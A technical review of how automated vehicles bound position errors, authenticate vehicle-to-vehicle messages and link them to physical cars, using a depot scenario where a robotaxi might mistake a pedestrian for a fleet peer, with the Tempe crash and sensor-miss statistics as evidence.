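When aircraft began to use GPS, positions could be badly wrong without warning. Aviation engineers responded with *integrity monitoring*, in which the positioning system continuously estimates how large its error could be. *The Role of Integrity Monitoring in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Nayak and Barth, 2025) reviews the methods and their use on the road.

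The system calculates a *protection level*, an upper bound on its position error at a chosen level of confidence. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system declares its position unavailable and the car must operate without it. The system must also issue an alert within a set time after a fault, called the *time to alert*. In the depot, that time must be well under four seconds.

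Recognition can have an alert limit too. If the predicted and sensed positions of Car B never differ by more than half the distance to the nearest person, a gate of that radius always includes Car B and always excludes the person. For a person 1.5 m away, the limit is 0.75 m. With Gaussian errors, sigma would have to be 0.14 m for the difference to exceed this only one time in a million. With an alert limit of 0.75 m, these cases can occur:

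| True error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.5 m | Car A uses the position safely |
| 0.2 m | 1.2 m | Unavailable: the position is good, but Car A cannot know this and honks |
| 0.6 m | 0.5 m | Misleading: the error is larger than the bound but still within the limit |
| 1.4 m | 1.2 m | Unavailable and misleading: Car A honks, although the bound is wrong |
| 1.4 m | 0.5 m | Hazardously misleading: Car A may take the person for Car B |

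Integrity risk measures how often the last case occurs.

In lane keeping, a car that overstates its uncertainty is being cautious, as this only makes the position unavailable more often. In recognition, it enlarges any matching gate that scales with the stated uncertainty, which allows more false matches. A sigma of 1.15 m, which an overcautious vehicle calculated in the simulation by Tu and colleagues, would give the gate a radius of 3.5 m. Car A therefore also needs a fixed upper limit, and should not attempt a match if the protection level is above 0.75 m.

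Nayak and Barth describe four ways to monitor errors. The oldest, *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM), needs at least five satellites, one more than a position requires, so that the receiver can check whether the measured distances agree. The receiver adds up the squared disagreements and compares the total with a chi-square threshold for n − 4 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of satellites. The original version was designed to detect a single faulty satellite. On a city street, several signals may bounce off the same building, and an error that affects them consistently can pass the check.

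A second method uses the same calculation as Car A's matching gate to compare each new measurement with the position that the car predicted from its earlier motion, and signals a fault if the difference is too large. A large difference can mean that Car B's position is faulty or that the object is not Car B. The calculation cannot show which, and Car A should sound its horn in either case. But a fault that moves Car B's reported position onto the person produces a small difference and passes both tests.

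The third method checks whether independent sensors agree about a feature such as a lane marking. The fourth avoids the bell curve altogether. The engineer gives each measurement a fixed interval that should contain the true value, and the software finds all the positions consistent with those intervals. It can also tolerate a few bad measurements. If m measurements each have a probability p of lying within their intervals, and the software allows up to q to be wrong, the risk of having more bad measurements than that is

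R = 1 − Σ C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(m−k), summed over k = m − q, …, m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m measurements. With ten measurements that are each 99% reliable, the risk is 0.4% if the software tolerates one bad measurement and 0.011% if it tolerates two. The formula assumes that measurements fail independently, which reflected signals often do not. The resulting bounds also tend to be wide, and wide bounds would often make recognition unavailable.

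Most of the work Nayak and Barth found concerns a single vehicle, mainly its satellite receiver. When vehicles cooperate, they usually use the data they exchange to correct satellite errors. Xiong and colleagues combined satellite positions with ultra-wideband distance measurements between vehicles and detected faults better than conventional RAIM, although obstacles between the radios caused errors. For systems in which cars share what their cameras and lidars detect, Nayak and Barth call integrity evaluation "almost non-existent". Researchers mostly use public recordings of such systems to test how well cars detect and track objects. The review covers only the positions of vehicles, not those of pedestrians and cyclists.

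Car A needs a bound on the difference between the position Car B calculated for itself and the position Car A's sensors measured for Car B. Existing methods mostly bound one car's error in its own position. A fleet operator could combine the two cars' separate bounds, but would have to show that the same fault cannot affect both.

### What current systems achieve

In a city, satellite positioning alone is much less precise than a sigma of 0.2 m. Nayak and Barth put its errors there at 5 to 10 m. They also describe a study by Ansari that predicted vehicles' relative positions after their radio link dropped out, but could guarantee only that errors stayed under 5 m.

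Ultra-wideband radio measures distance more precisely than direction. At 8 m, two bumper antennas give a sideways error of about 0.75 m, as worked out earlier, so a person 1.5 m to the side would fall inside the gate about 80% of the time. This error shrinks as the cars get closer, but it does not reach 0.2 m until Car B is about 2 m away, when Car A has only a second left.

Lidar matched to a stored map is the best candidate for the depot. In the driving simulator tests by Chao and colleagues, a car's own lidar mapping was accurate to between 0.09 m and 0.16 m, which is close to the 0.14 m that each car may contribute. However, those tests removed constant offsets before measuring the error, and a constant offset could place Car B's reported position on top of a pedestrian. Cars of the same fleet can use the same map, so if the map is a metre out of place, both cars' positions move by the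 same metre and the difference between them does not change. A fleet can therefore leave out most of the allowance for map errors, which takes up half of the budget in the 2022 requirements, but two companies with separate maps would need it.

In the real-road recordings studied by Sun and colleagues, the positions reported by a car and a roadside lidar differed by more than 1.5 m about a fifth of the time, even when the two had at least three objects in common. Those systems did not need to distinguish a car from a person beside it, so a purpose-built fleet should do better, but the result shows that large shifts are common enough to plan for.

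A fleet could measure its rare errors more easily in the depot than on the road. To confirm a rate of one failure in a hundred million hours, it would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which would take 3,000 cars driving day and night more than 11 years. For this reason, Reid and colleagues say that road testing alone cannot prove integrity. A false match probability of 2.5 in a million per encounter is easier to check. With a gate of 0.61 m, a person 1.5 m away can pass as Car B only if the difference between the predicted and sensed positions is wrong by at least 0.89 m. The fleet could record that difference whenever two of its cars meet and something else, such as a clear view of a number plate, confirms which car is which. About 1.2 million independent encounters without an error that large would support that probability with 95% confidence. If 3,000 cars each met ten peers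 a night, they would record that many in 40 nights. But encounters on the same night share satellites, map and weather, so the fleet would need to collect them over a much longer period and in every depot where it meant to rely on the result.

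## Tying a digital identity to a physical car

A precise position helps Car A only if the message carrying it is genuine and comes from the car in view. The V2V standards use digital signatures to verify that a message is genuine. Matching the message to the car in view needs a separate check, and engineers have tried several, from reading number plates to asking a car to move in an unpredictable way.

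### What a signature proves

Each equipped car has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. An organisation called a certificate authority issues it with a certificate, a short file that ties the public key to a device authorised to send messages. Car B's computer calculates a signature from each message and its private key, and transmits the message, signature and certificate together. Car A then takes four steps:

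1. It checks the authority's signature on the certificate.
2. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the message. If anyone has changed a digit of the latitude, this check fails.
3. It compares the time stamp with its own clock, because a recording of an old message still has a valid signature.
4. It checks that the authority has not withdrawn the certificate. In a fleet, it can also check that the certificate is on the operator's list.

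If all four succeed, an authorised device, or someone who has obtained its key, sent this message recently, and nobody altered it on the way.

The position in the message may still be wrong. If Car B's lidar map has slipped by 1.5 m, Car B signs the wrong position and every check succeeds. A valid signature also does not link the message to anything Car A's sensors detect. *PoF* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that a car can detect a vehicle behind it and still be unable to tie that vehicle to a message. *Cyclops* (Koplon, Nessaee and colleagues, 2024) describes how a distant sender with valid credentials could exploit this by reporting the position and speed of a real car near the victim. The victim's sensors find a car there, so comparing positions seems to confirm the claim.

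In a closed fleet, deliberate deception is less likely than an accidental mix-up, but either one leaves Car A relying on a plan that the object in front of it will not follow.

### Checking whether a position is plausible

A receiver can reject some false positions by testing them against other information. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes two tests. A car drops a report if the stated position is beyond radio range, since the message could not have arrived from there. It also estimates the sender's distance from the strength of the received signal and drops the report if

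|stated distance − estimated distance| > τ × estimated distance

where τ is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 25%, for example, the stated distance could be wrong by 2 m at 8 m and by 25 m at 100 m. The designers decided against also lowering the sender's trust score, because noisy estimates made honest cars lose trust. The test works only on messages that come directly from the sender, since a forwarded message has the signal strength of whoever passed it on.

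Car A can also look for an object at the stated position. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes software that compares each reported position with lidar and radar data in under 10 milliseconds, and sends the message for closer examination if nothing is there. When weather or buildings block the sensors, the software sends every message that contains a position for closer examination. In the depot, this test fails when a van hides Car B but not the person beside it, because the sensors detect the person close to the stated position.

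Other cars can contribute evidence. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) propose consistency checks for cars that share lists of what they detect. An object on a car's list should be visible from that car's position, a car that reports being within another's field of view should appear on the other's list, and two cars viewing the same area should agree on what is there. A car that disagrees with several others is probably wrong. In the depot, a parked Car C with a view past the van could report both Car B and the person. The team tested the wider system in a simulated roundabout, where sharing among six cars raised the proportion of occupied space they detected from 0.82 to 0.94. The tests did not measure how many false claims the checks would catch.

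Some checks are much too coarse for a depot. In *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026), a roadside unit accepts a car's reported path if at least 90% of the points lie on the road between that unit and the previous one, so a person and a car in the same lane would both pass.

### Detecting and reporting false messages

*Misbehaviour detection* is the search for false but correctly signed messages. *FAST-IDS* (2025) describes roadside units that analyse the messages they receive and send a misbehaviour report to the certificate authority when one looks abnormal. The authority can then withdraw the sender's certificate. Withdrawing the certificate protects other cars later but is far too slow to help Car A within four seconds. Temporary identifiers also make detection harder, because one car's false messages may appear under several names.

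Researchers mostly test detectors on simulated traffic. The standard dataset, VeReMi, began with five kinds of false position. An extended version covers 19 kinds of attack, and VeReMi NextGen adds 15 attacks on the European message format, according to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026). According to the same study, F2MD, a widely used test framework, evaluates detection and reporting but not how the receiving vehicle moves in response. A detector's score therefore does not show how often a car would wrongly brake or fail to warn.

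Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, tested a detector of false messages with some of the data missing, as it often is on real roads. The detector learned by trial and error, with a larger penalty for missing a false message than for a false alarm. With a fifth of the values missing at random, it classified 82% of cases correctly when the false sender repeated one position and 92% when the position changed at random. It outperformed a strong conventional method under ordinary gaps, but an attacker who exploited those gaps could evade it.

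These error rates are too high for deciding whether to withhold a warning. The detectors also don't address the problem in the depot, where Car A mistakes a person for Car B. Car B's message may be entirely true, so even a perfect detector would find nothing wrong with it.

### Recognising the sender by its appearance

*Zero-Knowledge Proof of Traffic* (2023) distinguishes hearing a car from seeing it. Car A hears Car B when it receives Car B's identifier by radio, and sees Car B when its camera reads the number plate. The simplest way to connect the two is to put the plate number in the car's certificate.

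*Vehicle Authentication via Monolithically Certified Public Key and Attributes* (2015) proposes certifying a car's public key together with its number plate and other features that another car can sense, such as special equipment, the colour of a repair or the sound of the engine. Car A would check Car B's certificate, read its plate and compare the two. To impersonate Car B, an attacker would have to remove its transmitter and perhaps install it in another car, which would also have to match the certified description. Each matching feature would raise Car A's confidence, so it could act on a partial match where little was at stake.

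A code printed on the car works the same way, and a fleet could place it where other cars' cameras see it best. But cameras misread codes and plates in poor light or blurred images, as Shen and colleagues note. Including a plate number in a certificate also defeats the purpose of temporary identifiers, so a fleet should send plate numbers only over its private channel.

Cars can also describe themselves by radio. Li, Lu and colleagues (2014) found in *ForeSight* that satellite positions alone were not accurate enough to identify an intended car. Their system also uses camera and radio data, including features such as colour that the cars transmit. In a case study, it sent one-fourteenth as many messages to the wrong drivers as a GPS-based method. A related system, RoadMap, uses a smartphone or dashboard camera and also compares how the cars move.

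In *FusionEye*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2019) tested how much visual detail a car needs to send. Two cars each detected the vehicles around them with a camera, and the software decided which detections were the same vehicle. It compared estimated distance and lane, then a 24-number summary of colour, then detailed image features. The system merged the two views with 88% accuracy when 5% of messages were lost and the rest arrived about 0.2 seconds late. Position and colour took tens of bytes, while the detailed features took between 1 and 100 kilobytes and improved accuracy only slightly.

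Colour and model would not distinguish one white Jaguar robotaxi from the next, but they would help Car A to rule out a person.

In *OmniView* (2015), a car that wants to address another broadcasts a picture of it, and the recipient recognises itself by comparing the picture with stored images of its own appearance. If Car A sent a picture of the person, Car B could reply that the picture did not show Car B. But Car B would probably mistake a picture of another car of the same model for one of itself.

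A vehicle can use light to tell one car from other identical ones. *Vehicle to Vehicle Authentication* (2015) outlines a scheme in which one vehicle sends another an optical challenge, and the reply depends on a physical component that an attacker cannot easily copy. This is meant to ensure that the reply comes from the vehicle itself and not from another one relaying it.

A simpler method could use the cars' existing lamps and cameras. Car A would send Car B a random pattern by radio, and Car B would flash it with a lamp for Car A's camera to detect. If the pattern lasted one second and had ten on-or-off intervals, an unrelated light would match it by chance about once in 1,024 attempts. The flashing would also show where Car B was in the camera image. If a van hid the lamp, Car A would not see the pattern and would not accept the match. The fleet would have to test the method in bright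 sunlight, rain and glare, and check that the flashing did not confuse people nearby.

### Comparing what two cars sense around them

Two cars that travel together should sense the same surroundings. Xu and colleagues turned this into a test called *Proof-of-Following* for platoons, which are lines of trucks or cars that drive close together and coordinate by radio. A car must show that it is following the platoon before it can join.

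Both cars measure the strength of the signal from nearby cellular towers. Hills and buildings block some of the signal, so its strength rises and falls along the road, and cars close together record similar rises and falls. The test has four steps:

1. The last car in the platoon checks the applicant's certificate and sends a start time, an end time and a radio frequency.
2. Both cars record the signal strength 20 times a second and smooth the readings to remove very local variation.
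3. The applicant signs and sends its readings.
4. The last car divides the readings into overlapping blocks of 400, calculates how strongly the two cars' readings correlate in each block, and accepts the applicant if enough blocks exceed a threshold.

Several blocks make the test much more reliable than one. If a true follower passes each block with probability f, its chance of passing at least m out of K blocks is

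F = Σ C(K, x) fˣ (1 − f)^(K−x), summed over x = m, …, K

Suppose a true follower passes 80% of blocks and an impostor passes 20%. If acceptance requires passing at least 11 of 20 blocks, the follower is accepted 99.7% of the time and the impostor 0.06%. The formula assumes that blocks are independent, which is only roughly true because each block shares half its readings with the next.

In tests with real cars on a closed section of freeway, cars 10 to 40 m apart passed nearly every time and cars more than 90 m apart never did. Between 40 and 90 m, the pass rate was 20% to 40%, so the test could not reliably tell a follower from an outsider. In Tucson traffic, an impostor who replayed signal readings recorded on the same route 70 minutes earlier failed every time.

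Each run took about 200 seconds. The test shows only that the applicant is nearby, not whether it is ahead, behind or in another lane. That is enough to keep a distant impostor out of a platoon, but in the depot three dozen cars could be within 40 m of Car A. A parked car would also record little variation, because most of the variation comes from driving.

Koplon and colleagues compared views of traffic instead of radio signals. In their method, Cyclops, the verifying car chooses when both cars photograph the area they can both see. Software detects passing vehicles in each picture and records which parts of the area are occupied. If the area has four parts and the middle two contain vehicles, both pictures should give 0110. A distant impostor would have to guess when and where vehicles pass.

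In simulation, 30 pictures taken over three seconds were enough to accept about 90% of genuine cars and almost no impostors. On real roads, the cars needed 100 pictures taken over ten seconds, mainly because satellite positions were imprecise and the cameras moved on the road. The team suggests that lidar or better cameras could reduce this to as few as one. But the method ignores pictures with no passing vehicles, so it would rarely work in a quiet depot lane at night.

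### Asking the car to move

A verifier can also ask a car to make a movement that nobody could have predicted and watch whether the object in view makes it. Dickey, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Wiggle*, designed such a test for platoons. The last car in the platoon, the verifier, does the following:

1. It checks the applicant's certificate and signature.
2. It picks several following distances at random, with a deadline for each, and encrypts them so that only the applicant can read them.
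3. It measures the distance to the car directly behind it at each deadline.
4. It accepts the applicant if every measurement is within 0.3 m of the distance it requested.

In the test, the cars travelled at 30 m/s and the verifier chose distances between 30 and 60 m. Its radar was accurate to 0.3 m, so it spaced the possible distances 0.6 m apart, which gave

M = (60 − 30) / 0.6 + 1 = 51

Suppose an impostor elsewhere sends the join request while an unrelated car happens to be behind the verifier. For each challenge, the verifier picks one of the 51 distances at random, and the car can match at most one of them at the deadline. The car therefore passes one challenge with probability at most 1/51 and K challenges with probability at most (1/51)^K, which is one in 2,601 for two challenges and about one in 345 million for five.

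Wiggle's challenges are slow. Each took about 10 seconds in simulation, because the applicant changed its distance gently enough that passengers would hardly notice. Moving 3 m closer took 7.6 seconds when the verifier held a steady speed, but 13.6 seconds when it had to slow from 30 to 27 m/s on the way. In the slower case, an honest applicant would have missed its deadline. The verifier can repeat the challenge or extend the deadline. The team tested Wiggle only in simulation.

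A dishonest car could try to pass the test by forwarding the challenges to an honest car that is also trying to join. The attack fails if the honest car knows which verifier to expect, because it will reject challenges that this verifier has not signed. Cars in one fleet can have each other's certificates in advance, but cars of different companies may not, and Wiggle does not protect them against this attack.

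In the depot, Car A could ask Car B to stop at a random distance between 3 and 7 m. With the same 0.6 m spacing, there would be only seven possible stopping points, so an unrelated person would stop at the right one by chance up to one time in seven. One challenge would take most of the four seconds. The bound also assumes that the object in view moves independently of the challenge. Someone walking beside Car B may well stop when it does, so the test is weakest against the person Car A is most likely to confuse with Car B.

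### Finding a car's movements in the sensor data

A car can add small random changes to its normal driving instead of making a special movement. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars*, developed this for a roadside unit that sees a car in danger and needs to know which network address to warn. Each car adds a random number, the *watermark*, to its speed, steering or brake commands several times a second, and sends both the commands and the watermark to the roadside unit. For each combination of sender and tracked object, the unit calculates

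r = v − u − e

where v is the object's measured speed, u the speed the sender's controls called for and e the watermark. If the object is the sender, r contains only noise. If it is another object, r also contains a watermark that the object never followed. The unit averages r² over time and matches the sender to the object with the smallest average.

The team tested the method first with miniature cars and then with two sedans on a runway. A self-driving Lincoln travelled at 10 m/s with random changes to its brake commands every tenth of a second, while a person drove another car about 2 m behind it. A commercial traffic radar measured both speeds. The software averaged the results over 20 readings, or two seconds, and the Lincoln's values were lower than the other car's, as they should have been.

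Two seconds of readings may be too few if the watermark is weak. Suppose the watermark has the same variance as the ordinary noise, and a second object travels at the sender's intended speed with the same noise but without the watermark. The mean of r² is then, on average, half as large for the right object as for the wrong one, but both means vary by chance. If the noise is Gaussian and independent between readings, the wrong object has the smaller mean about once in 15 attempts with 20 readings and about once in 65 with 40. A stronger watermark would make these mistakes rarer, but passengers might feel it.

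Ko and colleagues assume that every car is honest and that the roadside unit can see every car it is trying to match. The first assumption is reasonable within a fleet, but the second fails in the depot because of the van. If Car A can see only the person, the person has the smallest average by default, so Car A would also need an upper limit on the average. With the same weak watermark and 40 readings, a limit that accepted the real Car B 99% of the time would still accept nearly one in five people who kept to Car B's intended speed. In practice a person's speed varies with each step, so fewer would pass.

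A car's ordinary movements may be distinctive enough to identify it without a watermark. Ohio State University's *Motion Signature-Based Secure Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Identification Platform* compares movement reported by a phone or on-board device with movement seen by fixed equipment, for uses such as automatic payment and smart parking. This method needs no random braking, but Shen and colleagues warn that vehicles on the same road may follow the same speed pattern. That is more of a problem when several cars are queuing than when one car is making a three-point turn in a depot and the rest are parked.

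### Timing a radio reply

The ultra-wideband measurement described earlier relies on Car B to report its reply delay truthfully. *Distance bounding* is a stricter form that does not. Car A sends a rapid series of random bits, and Car B must answer each one immediately. No signal travels faster than light, so Car B cannot be further away than

distance = c × (round-trip time − shortest possible processing time) / 2

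A distant car cannot appear closer by answering early, because it does not know the next bit. It would have to guess, and would guess 20 bits correctly about once in a million attempts. It can seem further away by answering late, but that would only make Car A less likely to accept it.

The timing has to be extremely precise because light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond. Xu and colleagues describe one design that was accurate to centimetres but needed a custom ultra-wideband transceiver with a processing delay of 100 nanoseconds. If Car A allowed for that delay, a dishonest car with hardware that answered instantly could appear 15 m closer than it was. Koplon and colleagues add that distance bounding checks only location, and too imprecisely to show which lane a car is in.

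*CARBUROS* combines an ordinary digital exchange with a second channel that works only at close range. Its developers verified the protocol with ProVerif, a program that automatically searches for logical flaws in message exchanges. The verification shows that the steps are sound if the second channel is limited to close range, but not that a particular radio would meet that condition.

In the depot, Car A could use a secure distance measurement to detect that Car B was not where it claimed to be. It could also tell some people apart from Car B. If Car B is 8 m away and a person is 1.5 m in front of its bumper, their distances from Car A differ by 1.5 m, far more than the 0.1 m error assumed earlier for this radio. But a person to the side of Car B is at almost the same distance, so Car A would still need a camera or lidar to measure direction.

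### What Car A can use in four seconds

The methods differ most in how long they take and in whether they identify one specific car:

| Method | Time needed | Equipment | What others may learn | Identifies one car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Under a second | V2V radio | Temporary identifier | The sender, but not which object it is |
| Plate or printed code | One clear image | Camera | Permanent identity | Yes |
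| Colour and model | One clear image | Camera | Appearance | Not in a uniform fleet |
| Flashing lamp | About 1 second (estimate) | Camera and lamp | Very little | Yes, if the lamp is visible |
| Ambient radio signals | About 200 seconds | Cellular receiver | Signal record of the route | No, any car within about 40 m passes |
| Pictures of shared traffic | 3 seconds simulated, 10 on the road | Camera | Pictures of the surroundings | Yes, if enough traffic passes |
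| Random following distances | About 10 seconds per challenge | Distance sensor | Identity, to the verifier | Yes, the car directly behind |
| Random braking | About 2 seconds | Radar or camera, access to the brakes | Control commands | Yes, if the car is visible |
| Secure distance | Under a second | Special radio | Distance | No, only how far away the sender is |

Car A has less than four seconds, because the horn is useful only if the person or driver has time to react. If Car A must decide by the time the object is 4 m away, it has two seconds. That is too short for comparing radio signals or requesting random distances. Random braking would just fit, but its two-second average may not be reliable enough. Car A does have time to check a signature, measure a distance by radio and read a code or a flashing lamp. The signature shows that a fleet car sent the message, the radio measures how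 far away that car is, and the code or lamp shows which object is that car.

A fleet can also do the slow checks earlier. Once a verifier has linked a digital identity to a physical car, it can follow the car with its sensors, as Koplon and colleagues note. A camera at the depot gate could read Car B's plate when the car arrives, and fixed cameras could follow the car through the lot and send its current position to Car A. Car A would then have a confirmed identity for Car B even if Car B had just come round a corner. But tracking can fail when another vehicle passes in front of the car, as happened in the road test by Cantas and colleagues. The depot would then have to identify Car B again, so it would need a quick check as well as the one at the gate.

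Privacy matters mainly on the street, where a fleet could protect its passengers by encrypting identities and sending them only to its own cars. If two companies wanted their cars to recognise each other, they would have to agree on what to share. Until then, the cars would have no list of trusted certificates.

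## How a pedestrian or cyclist could be taken for a peer

All the checks so far compare Car B's message with an object that Car A's sensors have detected. If Car A has detected the wrong thing or outlined it badly, it can match a genuine message from Car B to a person. This can happen in several ways in the depot, and Car B's data are accurate in most of them.

### Car A matches the message to the wrong object

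If a parked van hides Car B from Car A, but Car A can still see a technician walking 1.5 m from Car B, Car A may match Car B's message to the technician.

Car A could avoid this mistake by checking whether it should be able to see Car B. Its lidar measures the distance to the first surface in every direction. If Car B should be 8 m away, and the lidar hits something 5 m away across Car B's whole expected width, no visible object can be Car B. A sideways error of 0.5 m shifts the expected direction by 3.6°, while Car B's 2 m wide front spans about 14°. The check therefore works well if the van hides the whole car, but is doubtful if the van hides only part of it.

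A track can also jump from one object to another. Tracking software predicts where each object should be a tenth of a second later and adds the nearest new detection to that object's track. Suppose Car B has stopped to let a cyclist cross a metre in front of its bumper. A bicycle 1.8 m long and 7 m away spans about the same angle as Car B's front at 8 m, so the cyclist can briefly block most of Car A's view of Car B. The software finds one object near where it expects Car B and adds it to Car B's track. The track then follows the cyclist, still labelled as Car B, and the software treats the real Car B as a new, unrecognised object when it reappears.

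A cyclist riding at 4 m/s leaves the 1.52 m gate after about 0.3 seconds, and the false match then ends if Car A repeats the position check with every message. If Car A checks identity only once, the mistake can last as long as Car A tracks the cyclist. It is safer for the software to lose track of a hidden car and give it a new number when it reappears, as in the road test by Cantas and colleagues, because the software must then identify the car again.

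A rule that only objects labelled as vehicles can match a peer fails when the label is wrong. Someone wheeling a bicycle between rows of parked cars makes a long shape with wheels, which the software may label a vehicle. Only the position check can then prevent a match.

### A person disappears into Car B's track

A technician is walking 0.3 m from Car B's door. Lidar software often groups points that are close together into one object. If it joins points less than 0.5 m apart, the car and the technician become a single object about 2.8 m wide. The middle of its front edge is 0.4 m to one side of Car B's, which gives d² = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, well inside the gate. Car A correctly identifies Car B but doesn't detect the technician as a separate object. Checking for a number plate or a flashing lamp would not reveal the mistake, because the object does include Car B.

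If Car A's sensors merge a pedestrian or cyclist with Car B into one track, the track's extra width could reveal the mistake. Car B broadcasts its size, so Car A should treat a track 0.8 m wider than that as Car B plus something else. This check needs lidar, because a camera's size estimates are too rough.

A passenger or technician may also get out of Car B after it stops 5 m away. Car A's match is still correct, and so is Car B's message that it is standing still, but the software may treat the open door and the person as part of the car until a gap opens between the person and the door. If the door sticks out by 1 m and the software needs a gap of 0.5 m, a person walking at 1.4 m/s becomes a separate object only after about a second. Car B could shorten this time by reporting the open door over the fleet's private channel, and Car A could then allow for someone stepping out.

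### Car A keeps an old match for too long

Car A will often lose sight of Car B for a moment, for example when someone walks past. An engineer might keep each match for a second or two so that Car A does not honk at every interruption. Suppose Car B turns into a stall during those two seconds and a person steps out from behind the next parked car. The person can walk 2.8 m in that time, far enough to reach the middle of the lane where Car B was. If Car A still applies the old match to whatever is there, it will take the person for Car B and not honk.

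### The Tempe crash

Engineers at Uber's self-driving unit also built in a short delay to avoid false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of their test cars, a modified Volvo SUV, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software recorded:

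| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
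| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It then usually treated the woman as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software assumed that she was travelling along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do, but she was walking across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

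Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than its design allowed. In such an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber called this *action suppression* and had added it because it feared that false alarms would cause needless, violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, a crash was unavoidable. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

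When the one-second delay began, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. If it had started braking at once and reached 7 m/s² as quickly as Uber's later software allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual collision.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator, who was looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber relied on the operator as a backup during the delay and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. In a simulation that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

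The errors in Tempe could also make peer recognition fail, although the software there did not mistake the woman for a known car, and its delay applied to any emergency that called for such hard braking. A rule that only vehicles can match a peer would not have ruled her out as a peer whenever the software classified her as a vehicle. If Car A discarded a track's history each time the label changed, it would lose the evidence that the object had not been moving like Car B. A one-second delay would use up a quarter of the time Car A has in the depot, where there is no operator to step in.

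Uber later made its software keep an object's history when the label changed, and removed the delay in stages. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time to avoid her. Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms, although its cars were by then testing at no more than 25 mph. Depot traffic is slower still, so better tracking might prevent some needless reactions without suppressing any.

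### How often sensors miss people

Detectors have improved since 2018, but they still miss many people who are partly hidden. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones in KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. A person behind a van stays behind it from frame to frame, so checking more camera frames helps much less than it would if the misses were independent. With independent misses, the chance of missing a largely hidden pedestrian in ten frames in a row would be about two in a million.

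The same study offers a partial remedy, which estimates a pedestrian's distance in two ways from a single camera image and treats disagreement between the estimates as a sign that something hides part of the body. Given one heavily hidden pedestrian and one visible one at 5 to 10 m, the method picked the hidden one 92% of the time, though that figure rests on only ten hidden people. Car A could use such a signal to tell that its view of a pedestrian is incomplete, but not to find somebody it has missed entirely.

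*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several pedestrian detectors and found that they did worst when a person's legs were hidden, as they are behind a low, wide obstacle such as a car. The detectors also missed more people who stood with their legs together or were side-on to the camera. Car B's bonnet would hide the legs of a technician standing behind it, and a technician crossing in front of Car A would be side-on to its camera.

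Lidar fills some of the gaps but has its own trouble with small objects. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared the two sensors on 187,544 objects in nuScenes, another public dataset. The camera detected an object that the lidar missed in these shares of cases:

| Object | Detected by the camera but not the lidar |
|---|---|
| Bicycle | 14.2% |
| Pedestrian | 13.7% |
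| Car | 5.3% |
| Truck | 2.9% |

Such gaps were most common between 10 and 30 m, where they affected 11.3% of all objects. The study's measure of the two sensors' combined coverage of the scene fell from about 0.95 within 10 m to 0.42 beyond 50 m. Car A is in the best range at 8 m, but if it starts matching earlier to gain time, it will be farther away, where a person is easier to miss.

*MR-LiDAR* (2026), which tested four roadside lidars, also found that larger motor vehicles were easier to detect and locate than smaller, slimmer road users. With the coarsest lidar, the two detectors in the test misplaced objects by an average of 0.23 m and 0.31 m, even at very close range. Errors that large would exceed the 0.14 m each car may contribute if Car A is to reliably tell Car B from a person 1.5 m away.

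Darkness weakens cameras much more than lidar or radar, which send out their own signals. In Tempe, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but she appeared on the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before it. People detected only by a camera are therefore probably at greatest risk at night, when robotaxis return to their depots.

These studies measure how often sensors miss people. To judge a rule that only objects labelled as vehicles can match a peer, a fleet operator would also need to know how often its software labels a detected person as a vehicle. The operator could measure this in its own depot by having staff check recordings of people walking, cycling and pushing trolleys among the cars.

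### Robotaxi collisions with pedestrians and cyclists

A missed detection in one frame seldom leads to a collision, because a car combines several sensors over many frames and leaves room for error. Waymo counted seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. It estimated that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance. For cyclists, the figures were nine and 65. Seven is a small count, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 14, is far below 93.

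These are the company's own comparisons. It derived the human figures from police reports, raised them to allow for unreported injuries and adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from an American road safety institute, supports them. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so their rates are unknown.

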